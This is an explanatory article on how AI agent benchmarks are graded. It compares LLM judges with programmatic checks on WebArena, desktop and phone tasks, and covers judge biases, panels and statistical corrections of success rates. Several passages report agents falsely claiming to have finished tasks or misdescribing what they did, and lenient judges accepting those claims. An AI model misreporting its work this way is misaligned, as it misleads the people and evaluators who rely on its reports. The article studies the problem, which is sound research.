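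Style bias is a preference for how an answer looks or sounds over what it contains. Soumik tested it with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain paragraphs and the other with headings and lists. On a scale where zero means no preference and +1 means that the judge always prefers the formatted version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Style bias was larger than the order or length bias in the same study for every model except Llama, whose preference for longer answers was slightly stronger.

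Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it 73–97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) mentions a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and LLM judges.

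Bias toward confident answers needs a different test. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a model rewrites wrong answers to sound completely certain, without changing the claims or adding sources. If the judge accepts the rewritten answers more often, the tone must be the reason.

The most important confident statement an agent makes is that it has finished the task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 human-labelled runs by agents that operated websites, phones and desktop computers. In two-thirds of their errors, the judges passed a task that the agent hadn't completed. In many of the hardest cases, the agent's last message claimed success.

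Sun and colleagues then changed what the judges could see. Using different screenshots flipped 5–7% of the verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge did. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions flipped 22.7%. They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, which lets false claims through. That is plausible, but removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so much of it was useful evidence. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would change only the last message of a failed run.

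WebJudge considers an agent's actions and ignores its closing message, which looks sensible because the actions are useful and the message is suspect. This can't work when the task is to answer a question, because the closing message is then the result. More generally, text inside a run can sway a judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows that a misleading statement can change a verdict even when the judge can check the environment.

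### Lenient judges

A lenient judge passes too many failed runs. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) defines this bias as recognizing correct answers well but wrong ones poorly. Counting a judge's false passes and false fails separately tests for it.

The table uses Sun and colleagues' results. The actual success rate of the runs was 43%, and the last column shows the rate each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Real successes it passed | Real failures it passed | Success rate it would report |
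|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 12.8% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 18.2% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 74% |

Across all the judges, false passes outnumbered false fails by three to one, and for the strongest judges by about two to one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception. It failed about a fifth of the real successes, and the success rate based on its grades was nearly correct because its false passes and false fails cancelled out.

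The results were far worse on 284 difficult runs, many of which the human labellers had disagreed on. Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge, was right on 69.7% of them, and GPT-4o marked 83% of the failed runs as passes. Bias on these runs matters for a leaderboard because a stronger agent's failures may look more like successes than a weaker agent's do.

A judge can be accurate overall and still err mostly in one direction on borderline cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale on written answers, and their accuracy averaged 96.5%. On answers that nearly agreed with the reference, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false passes, and all of GPT-5.5's were false fails. Longer, more detailed prompts made judges stricter, but more reasoning effort did not.

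A judge can become more lenient when most of the examples in its prompt are acceptances. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge given such examples accepted 86% of answers about videos, on a test where people accepted 56.5%. When the examples were balanced or mostly rejections, the judge stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. Checking the balance of the examples takes little effort and is worth doing.

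A stronger judge helps but costs more. Sun and colleagues put the cost of grading their 1,019 runs at about \$100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and \$45 with GPT-5.5. The best judge costing under \$3 was right on 57% of the difficult runs.

Another option is to estimate the bias from a labelled sample and correct for it. *Beyond Consensus* does this with a regression, but the basic idea needs only a line of arithmetic. If a judge reports a success rate $q$, passes a share $s$ of real successes and passes a share $f$ of real failures, then the true success rate is

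$$t = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For GPT-4o in the table, this gives $(0.594 - 0.310)/(0.968 - 0.310)$, or 43%, which is correct because the error rates come from the same runs. GPT-4o passed 31% of failures in the whole set but 83% in the difficult part, so error rates measured on one agent's runs could give a badly wrong correction for another's. The labelled sample should therefore include runs from every agent on the leaderboard.

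### Favourite points on a scale

Judges that give ratings instead of verdicts may use only part of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that judges in earlier studies of written answers avoided the extremes and gave too many middling scores. Other judges bunch their ratings at the top. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the last model in the combined ranking still received 66% of the available points.

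One way to isolate the effect is to reverse the scale, so that 5 means "very poor" instead of "excellent", and convert the new scores back before comparing them with the old ones. A judge that applies the descriptions correctly should give equivalent ratings. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) does this and also has the judge score again on the original scale, so that ordinary inconsistency isn't counted as bias. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) changes the order of the rubric, the labels of the scores and the score attached to a reference answer, which can act as an anchor.

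The bias does appear when LLM judges rate agents' runs. Sun and colleagues had judges rate how well the agent's actions served the request in the successful runs in their benchmark. Human raters had used two levels, but the judges gave the top rating almost regardless of the run. GPT-5.5, the best judge on this task, scored 58.7% on a measure where giving every run the same rating would score 50%. It did better at rating wasted steps on three levels, scoring 68.2% where a constant rating would score 33%.

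Judges were generally better at ranking the runs than at choosing the right rating, so a benchmark can recover some information by using labelled examples to set its own cut-offs. Pass-or-fail questions avoid judges' tendency to favour certain numbers, but the cut-off then depends on how lenient the judge is.

Differences in how judges use a scale can also hide self-preference or be mistaken for it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. But it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers, because it scored those even lower.

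### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several models, usually by majority vote. Like repeated votes by one judge, a panel helps most when the mistakes are independent. But judges tend to fail on the same items, and a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on 1,000 items where the judges had to choose the right label for a text. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

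$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or 2.2 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. No voting rule can correct those 51, because nobody on the panel has the right answer. Choosing members from different companies doesn't fully solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

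The gains on agents' runs are just as modest. A vote among Sun and colleagues' top three judges was about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, at several times the cost. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the runs, but voting doesn't reveal which one. Panels might do better on narrower questions, such as Peng and colleagues' coding criteria, where three models rarely made the same errors.

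A panel is more useful against family preference, because its members favour different agents. Suppose each judge gives agents from its own family six extra points. If one judge from each of three families scores every run and the benchmark averages the scores, agents from those families all gain two points, so the gaps between them stay the same. But an agent from a fourth family falls two points behind them. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel with one judge from each of five families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's membership altered 18.5% of the pairwise results, compared with a panel that gave each family equal weight.

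Leniency doesn't cancel in this way. If all three judges believe an agent that falsely says it has moved the booking, the panel passes the run even though the customer is still on the 14:30 flight.

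## How often does each kind of grader agree with human experts?

Agreement with human experts varies widely between studies. On web tasks, official grading programs missed almost half of the runs that experts considered successful. On desktop tasks, a program agreed with people on 94% of runs and an LLM judge on only 79%. Most of the difference seems to come from the program's quality and the information available to each grader.

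### Web tasks

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, and experts labelled every run. Of the runs that the benchmarks' own programs passed, 83.8% were successes according to the experts (precision), but the programs passed only 55.9% of all the successful runs (recall). The most precise LLM judge, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final web page, had a lower precision of 69.8% and a higher recall of 83.1%.

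String matching caused some of the missed successes. In one WebArena task, the agent has to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. One agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the program marked the answer wrong because it accepted only the words "Acadia National Park".

The judge's false passes often came from a missed detail. When a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, the agent found it, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another run, an agent opened the second item in the first row of a shop page instead of the second item in the second row. The agent's reasoning described the item as the right one, and the judge accepted that description.

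Precision also varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On WorkArena, which consists of basic tasks in business software, the programs' precision was 100% and the GPT-4o judge's was 94.6%. On AssistantBench, which consists of questions about the live web, the programs' precision was 25% and the judge's was 77.8%. AssistantBench has only 33 tasks, so a few verdicts could change its figures a lot.

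### Desktop tasks

*OpenComputer*, from May 2026, has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Its grading programs read the application's state, for example by querying its database or parsing a saved file, and an average task has about seven checks. In the comparison mentioned earlier, the programs matched people's verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, while the LLM judge matched them on 95.

The judge graded from screenshots, where some mistakes are very hard to see. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent cells but typed both into one. The result looks almost right on screen, but a program that reads the workbook can check the contents of each cell.

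On individual checks the two graders were closer, agreeing with people 97.3% and 92.2% of the time. A judge that was right on 92.2% of checks and made independent errors would get all seven checks right in only about 57% of runs. The judge's actual verdict on the whole run was right 79% of the time, partly because many errors on single checks don't change the outcome. For example, if an agent forgot to save the file, the run fails even if the judge is wrong about the formatting.

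The grading programs had been repaired before this test. The researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and had both the programs and an LLM evaluator grade the runs. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the researchers traced 76 of those disagreements to errors in the program. An automated procedure then repaired 68 of the 76. In the photo application darktable, for example, a program looked in the wrong database file and reported that a tag was missing when the agent had created it correctly. On the 120 labelled runs, the repairs raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the programs' agreement with people was only about six points higher than the judge's, a difference of about seven runs.

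The choice of tasks also favoured code checks. The researchers selected tasks partly for having a state that a program could inspect, and left out 17 with criteria that code couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes. The result is a fair test of code checks on tasks designed around them, but not on desktop work in general.

### Tool-calling plans

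The third study, Verma and colleagues' AgentJudgeBench (August 2026), uses a program as its main standard. It contains 3,808 synthetic records from 15 business domains, each with a request, 8–19 available tools and a reference plan of two to five calls. Every request has an easy, a medium and a hard version, and the harder versions are phrased more vaguely. Five models write plans, and six LLM judges score each plan for tool selection, argument structure, order and coverage, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The scoring program does the same, using the four formulas described earlier.

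If the program gives a plan a score of $p$ on one of the four aspects and the judge gives it $\ell$, their agreement is $1 - |p - \ell|$. The reported figure is the average over all aspects and records. An agreement of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the judge was right 80% of the time, and it isn't comparable with the 79% in the desktop study.

All six judges agreed less with the program on harder requests. For plans by Llama 3.3 70B, the judge QwQ-32B's agreement fell from 96.6% on easy requests to 87.5% on hard ones with the reference plan, and from 95.6% to 84.4% without it. Across the study, the decline was about 1.5 times as steep without the reference.

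Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without a reference, all six judges converge to a band of 77–82%, but the paper's results for individual plan writers range from 69.0% to 84.6%. All six judges stay within the band only on plans by Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4. Averaged over the five plan writers, the judges are close to one another, at 78–80%, but their results depend heavily on whose plans they read.

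The definition of agreement may explain this. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an agreement of $1 - |p - 1| = p$ on each plan, where $p$ is the program's score for that plan. The table compares this imaginary judge with the real ones on hard requests without a reference.

| Plan writer | Judge that always gives full marks | Six real judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
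| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

The two columns may average the records slightly differently, so gaps of about a point mean little. Even so, on Llama 3.3 70B's plans, the real judges did no better than a judge that didn't read the plans. Verma and colleagues attribute the convergence mainly to the difficulty of the task. A simpler explanation is that, without a reference, the judges gave nearly every plan full marks, as their prompt told them to do by default. Agreement would then have fallen on hard requests because the plans got worse. Changing the default to 0.5 raised agreement by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B's plans but by only 0.4 for Llama 3.3 70B's, so the prompt isn't the full explanation.

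### When a reference answer misleads the judge

Showing the judges the reference plan raised agreement with human experts for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One user asked for the growth rate of the bacteria in a contaminated cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature. The agent's plan left out the call for the shelf life, and the program gave it 0.67 for order. Without the reference, Gemini gave it 0.5, but the fault it cited was a repeated call rather than the missing one. With the reference, Gemini described the sequence as logical and gave it full marks.

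To find out whether the judges were using the reference, Verma and colleagues replaced it with one from an unrelated record. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B's plans on hard requests:

| Judge | Right reference | Wrong reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 78.9% | 84.6% |

QwQ-32B apparently ignored an unrelated reference. Gemini did equally badly with a relevant reference and an unrelated one, and better with none, which the researchers call anchoring. Having any reference at all seems to have changed how Gemini graded. It can't have been comparing the calls one by one, because its agreement with the human experts would then have collapsed when it was given an unrelated reference, which nearly always names different tools.

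For the same two judges, plans and difficulty, the study's main results give higher figures with the right reference than the table does: 87.5% for QwQ-32B and 82.2% for Gemini. By those figures, the wrong reference lowered both judges' agreement with the program by about three points, so Gemini made some use of the reference's content. On both sets of figures, Gemini agreed with the program more when it saw no reference, but the evidence for pure anchoring is weaker than the table suggests.

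Verma and colleagues found that people agreed with the grading program 92.7% of the time overall. Agreement was 98.3% on coverage, 97.5% on order, 92.5% on tool selection and only 82.5% on argument structure. In most of the argument disputes, the agent had added an optional argument that the tool allows but the reference plan lacks. The program took off half a point for this, while the annotator saw nothing wrong. Only one person checked each record, and that person could see the program's score beforehand, which probably raised agreement.

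When the judges were rescored against the human-corrected values, GPT-OSS-120B came first with 79.4%, and QwQ-32B, which had been closest to the program, fell to third. The exact numbers are doubtful because people corrected 35 of 480 scores, which can move an average by at most 7.3 points, but four of the six judges dropped by more than that.

### Newer judges on phone tasks

The judges in the web study date from 2024 and early 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested 30 newer judges on its 931 phone runs, combining each of six judging methods with each of five models. Two to four annotators labelled each run. They agreed 88.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. The judges matched the final labels on 76.4% to 90.9% of runs. The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots.

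For the runs from the AndroidWorld benchmark, the study compares the benchmark's own grading programs with three judges that use the same simple method.

| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's programs | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% |

The programs and GPT-5-mini differ in the same direction as the graders in the web study, but both do much better than those graders, and their accuracy differs by about five of the 205 runs. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern, because it missed a quarter of the successes, twice as many as the programs. A more capable model therefore isn't necessarily a better or more lenient judge.

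*iPrefBench* (October 2026) reports even higher agreement, with its judge matching human annotators on 95.7% of rubric criteria over 100 phone runs (kappa 0.89). As in the desktop study, agreement tends to be higher on single criteria than on whole runs. Each annotator labelled a separate half of the runs, so there is no rate of agreement between humans for comparison. A second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave the same success verdict as the first on 96.4% of runs, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

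### Why the studies disagree

The web programs often compared an answer with a fixed string, while the desktop programs read the application's state and had been through a round of repairs. Calling both "programmatic grading" obscures these differences. Faulty reference answers can make a program's grades even less accurate, as in τ-bench's airline tasks.

The judges also had different evidence. Screenshots may never show a spreadsheet's formulas or a terminal's earlier output, and a better model can't fully make up for that missing information. More of the result is visible on a phone. When the phone study gave its judges 48 screenshots instead of only the last one, accuracy rose by 2.4–7.0 points.

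Newer models probably explain part of the improvement since the web study, but the tasks and agents changed too, so we can't tell how much. In the phone study, changing only the model shifted a method's accuracy by 5.6–10.5 points.

### What the errors do to a success rate

Precision and recall determine how far a reported success rate is from the true one. Let $TP$ be the number of successes that the grader passes, $FP$ the failures it passes and $FN$ the successes it fails. The grader reports $TP + FP$ successes, and there are really $TP + FN$. So

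$$\frac{\text{reported rate}}{\text{true rate}} = \frac{TP + FP}{TP + FN} = \frac{TP/(TP+FN)}{TP/(TP+FP)} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the programs in the web study, this ratio is $0.559/0.838$, or 0.67. If an agent really succeeds on 30% of tasks, the programs would report a success rate of about 20%. The GPT-4o judge's ratio is $0.831/0.698$, or 1.19, so it would report about 36% for the same agent.

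A grader's reported success rate matches the true rate whenever its precision equals its recall, even if both are poor. Raising precision can therefore make the reported rate less accurate if recall falls. In the phone study, passing a run when at least three of six GPT-5-mini judges passed it gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%, which overstates the success rate by about 4%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%, so the reported rate would be 71% of the true rate.

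The ratio applies only to the mix of runs that produced it, because precision depends on how many runs succeed. An agent that fails often gives the grader more chances to make a false pass. The share of successes that a grader passes and the share of failures that it passes are more stable. At a true rate of 30%, the web study's figures imply that the programs pass 4.6% of failures and the judge 15.4%. If those shares stay the same, the graders would report these rates for weaker and stronger agents:

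| True success rate | Programs report | Judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 22.2% |
| 30% | 20.0% | 35.7% |
| 50% | 30.3% | 49.3% |
| 70% | 40.5% | 62.8% |

The same judge more than doubles a weak agent's score and lowers a strong agent's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point where the bias changes direction. If a grader passes a share $s$ of successes and $f$ of failures, it overstates the success rate when the true rate is below $f/(f + 1 - s)$ and understates it when the true rate is above. For this judge, that point is about 48%.

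### How the ranking can change

A grader that makes more mistakes on one agent than on another can rank the two agents in the wrong order. This happened with both kinds of grader in Lù and colleagues' results on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | Programs | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
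| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts gave GPT-4o a success rate nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL's, but the programs and the LLM judge both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher. The programs understated GPT-4o's rate by 39% and Qwen2.5-VL's by 11%, while the judge overstated GPT-4o's by 18% and Qwen2.5-VL's by 58%. Because both graders ranked the models in the same order, comparing them with each other would not have revealed the error.

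The percentages correspond to about 78 runs for each of these two agents, so the experts put GPT-4o ahead by seven runs, while the opposite results put it behind by three runs and two runs. With more tasks, the ranking might have matched the experts'. The programs' result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to explain by the small number of runs, because its lead over Qwen2.5-VL fell from 22 points under the experts' grading to about one under the programs'.

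An agent's habits could cause such differences. An agent that answers in full sentences will lose more points to string matching, and one that confidently misdescribes the page will gain more from an LLM judge that accepts its description. The published rates don't show whether either happened here.

In the phone study, which ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, changing the judge moved agents by up to 13 places. A judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking, while its precision had no correlation. The study measured these scores and the ranking agreement on the same runs, so the relationship may be weaker on new ones. Still, precision alone is probably a poor basis for choosing a judge.

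### Correcting a score with human labels

If experts label some of the runs, a benchmark can estimate $s$ and $f$ and use the correction from the previous section, $t = (q - f)/(s - f)$, to convert the reported rate $q$ to the true rate $t$. The correction works for code checks as well as LLM judges. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes $s$ is larger than $f$, meaning that the judge does better than guessing.

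Suppose a judge grades 1,000 runs by one agent and passes 370. Experts label another 200 randomly chosen runs by the same agent and find 60 successes and 140 failures. The judge passes 50 of the 60 successes, so $s = 0.833$, and 21 of the 140 failures, so $f = 0.15$. The corrected rate is $(0.37 - 0.15)/(0.833 - 0.15)$, or 32.2%.

The experts' sample is small, so $s$ and $f$ are themselves uncertain. Lee and colleagues include this in the standard error:

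$$SE = \frac{1}{s - f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-t)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{t^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs that only the judge graded, $m_1$ is the number of labelled successes and $m_0$ is the number of labelled failures. In the example, the standard error is 4.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±8.6 points. Without the correction, the margin would appear to be ±3.0 points, but the interval would be centred on the wrong number. Three-quarters of the variance comes from the labelled sample, so even if the judge graded an unlimited number of runs, the margin would only shrink to ±7.4 points.

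The experts' labels alone give 30.0% with a margin of ±6.4. In this example, the benchmark would have done better to ignore the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when the formula beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged runs. If a judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, the formula helps only when that accuracy is at least about 85%. At 85%, the true rate must also be near 50%, while at 90% it can be anywhere between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the formula to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

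Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It measures how much the judge overstates the success rate on the labelled runs and subtracts that from the judge's score on the rest. In the example, the judge passes 35.5% of the labelled runs and the experts pass 30%. The judge passes 37.0% of the unlabelled runs, so the estimate is $37.0 - 5.5 = 31.5\%$. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the experts' rate and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's two scores, choosing the fraction that minimises the variance of the estimate.

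| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 37.0% | ±3.0, ignoring bias |
| Expert labels alone | 30.0% | ±6.4 |
| Correction with $s$ and $f$ | 32.2% | ±8.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 31.5% | ±6.2 |
| PPI++ | 30.8% | ±5.1 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the older correction in large samples. However, prediction-powered inference requires the labelled runs to resemble the rest. If experts labelled an earlier batch in which the agent succeeded more often, the judge would have overstated the success rate by a different amount in that batch, and subtracting that amount would give the wrong result. Lee and colleagues show that the older correction still works in that case, as long as $s$ and $f$ haven't changed.

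### Labels from one agent may not suit another

Labeling one agent's runs and reusing its $s$ and $f$ for the whole leaderboard can widen a false lead. Suppose agent A actually succeeds on 40% of tasks and agent B on 35%. The judge passes 83% of both agents' successes and 15% of A's failures, but 30% of B's failures because B's reports are more persuasive. The judge's overall pass rates are then 42.2% for A and 48.6% for B. Correcting both with A's $s$ and $f$ gives 40.0% for A, which is right, but 49.3% for B, which widens B's false lead from about six points to nine.

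Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the distortion grows as $s - f$ shrinks, because the formula divides by that difference. In tests on exam questions, the judge Mistral Large had an $s - f$ of 0.38 for biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, had similar values for the two models on mathematics, 0.67 and 0.64. In one comparison, reusing the labels produced a confident lead for the wrong model. Fiedler recommends reporting $s - f$ for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting any correction. Similar values are necessary for safe reuse but don't guarantee it.

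*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, has a good design for collecting expert labels on every agent's runs. Three experts independently labelled 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations. They saw the same evidence as the judge, including database changes, but not its verdicts. This tests how well the judge interprets the evidence, but it can't reveal failures the evidence doesn't show. Twenty runs per agent are also too few to correct individual scores. If ten of an agent's 20 runs succeeded, the margin on $s$ alone would be more than 20 points either way.

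## When should a benchmark use code, a judge or both?

Whether an LLM judge grades more accurately than a program can vary from task to task, so it makes sense to choose a grader for each task, or even for each criterion. The choice depends mostly on what evidence a run leaves and how many different outcomes would count as success.

### Tasks that suit code

Code works best when a program can read the outcome directly, either from a state such as a database or from an answer with a fixed type, such as a date or an amount. Code suits the airline rebooking because one row in the bookings table shows which flight the customer is on. It also suits a task from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, that asks which customer has cancelled most often, because a program can compare the name given with the correct one.

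The designers also have to be able to list the correct outcomes. Another WebArena task is to ask on a forum whether the user needs a car in New York. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) grades it by finding the latest post and checking that it is in the "nyc" forum and contains the words "a car in NYC". The forum check is sound because only one forum is right. The wording check is weaker because "Do I need a car in New York City?" would fail and an advert for "a car in NYC" would pass.

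Code also helps when scores have to stay comparable for a long time. If a team tests an agent in January and its successor in December with the same tasks and grading program, the grader can't cause a difference between the two scores. With an LLM judge, the team also has to make sure that the underlying model hasn't changed.

### Tasks that suit a judge

There are thousands of good ways to reply to an angry customer. A program could check that a reply mentions the right refund, but not whether it is polite or deals with the complaint. Similarly, a program can count the slides in a presentation and find the title on each, but a person or a judge looking at the slides is more likely to notice if the layout makes them unreadable.

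Judges can also grade conduct that the environment's state doesn't record, such as whether the rebooking agent asked for consent. Designers can sometimes change a tool so that the state does record it. If `change_flight` required a confirmation code that only the customer had, a program could check for consent. This would make the task slightly easier, though, because the agent could no longer change the flight without asking.

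### WebArena's two kinds of grading

WebArena has 812 tasks. When a task asks for information, Zhou and colleagues compare the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways. An exact match requires identical text, and a looser match only requires the answer to contain the reference. For answers that could take many forms, they use a "fuzzy" match, in which GPT-4 judges whether the two mean the same thing. When a task changes something on a website, a program looks up the result in the database, through the site's programming interface (API) or on the page.

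Only 82 tasks needed the judge, GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 examples by hand and agreed with it on 39. In 49 of the 82 tasks, the answer is a date or a duration, so the judge mostly has to recognise that "2h58min" and "2 hours 58 minutes" are the same. It made no mistakes on 1,800 generated examples of this kind.

WebArena's judge did worse on a question that needed arithmetic. The task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the correct answer was 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the judge marked this correct. Zhu and colleagues, who report the case, criticise WebArena for not validating its judge, although their own item-by-item assessment credits it for the test described above. WebArena did test its judge, but mostly on changes of format.

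The judge also accepted an empty reply on impossible tasks, where the expected answer is "N/A", so an agent that does nothing can pass 4.4% of WebArena's tasks. An agent can also pass the looser string match by copying a long list that includes the right item. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's faults inflate scores by 1.4–5.2%.

Human reviewers have since found larger errors in the other direction. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 agents on 165 of the tasks with the original grading, then reviewed the failed runs. In each of four set-ups, 9 to 14 of those runs had in fact succeeded, which adds 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points to the success rate. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format and successful changes that the final check missed. The reviewers didn't recheck the passes, so false passes could offset part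 of the gain.

These false fails also exaggerated the difference between two step limits. When the agent used an add-on that keeps notes, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps seemed to reduce successes from 49 to 43. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57.

### How WebArena-Verified removed the judge

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks and replaced the grading but kept the websites. ServiceNow, a business software company, maintains the resulting benchmark, WebArena-Verified.

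The judge had graded only text answers, so the main step was to make those answers easier to compare. Agents now return them in a structured format with separate fields for the kind of task, its status and the data. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the agent has to find the number of orders in each month. It returns a list of months and counts, and the program converts each value according to its type before comparing it, so "Jan" and "January" both match.

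Some questions were too open for a program to grade. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes one that first asked for the main criticisms of a product, along with the relevant sentences from its reviews. The new version asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer, which a program can compare with a list.

The structured format also prevents some false passes. An agent that misunderstood a request for data could open the right page, report nothing and still pass the original check. It now fails because it must declare the type of task it performed, and it would declare navigation instead of retrieval.

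For tasks that change something, El hattami and colleagues check the website's backend state. ServiceNow's current release instead checks a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website. It looks for the right request, such as the one that submits a forum post, and a successful response from the server. This check doesn't break when a page's layout changes, and anyone with the recording can grade the run again without the website. It's a little weaker than reading the database, since a server could accept a request and then fail to save the change.

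The rewrite reduced false fails by about 11% on the one baseline agent that El hattami and colleagues tested. This result doesn't show how many false fails remain or whether other agents would benefit as much. Gan and colleagues' review doesn't show this either, because it used the original grading.

Grading from browser traffic also depends on the agent using a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares a browser agent with one that calls the websites' APIs directly. Some of the new checks didn't work for the API agent, so the researchers combined the revised tasks with WebArena's older checks of answers and website state.

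### Does code-only grading leave out too much?

The reworded review question shows the main objection to grading only with code. Finding every review with two stars or fewer tests whether an agent can use the website. Picking out the main criticisms, which is what the user wanted, also tests whether the agent can tell what matters. If designers reword or drop every task that code can't check, as OpenComputer's designers did with 17 tasks, their benchmark ends up measuring what is easy to verify.

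Defenders of the rewrite can reply that it changed very little. Of the 82 tasks that used the judge, 49 had dates or times as answers. The other 33 make up about 4% of WebArena. The web benchmark *TimeWarp* has both a judge and code checks, and it checks 229 of its 231 goals with code. Vague questions are also hard for anyone to grade fairly, because two people may disagree about, for example, which criticisms are the main ones.

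This is a good defence of WebArena-Verified, but it doesn't show that code can check most of what people do on the web. Zhou and colleagues deliberately designed tasks with outcomes that are easy to imagine, such as a new product page, so the tasks were a selective sample of web use long before anyone removed the judge.

The objection has stronger evidence in programming. As mentioned earlier, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback. But anyone who read the benchmark score as the share of issues an agent could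 resolve in practice would be badly misled.

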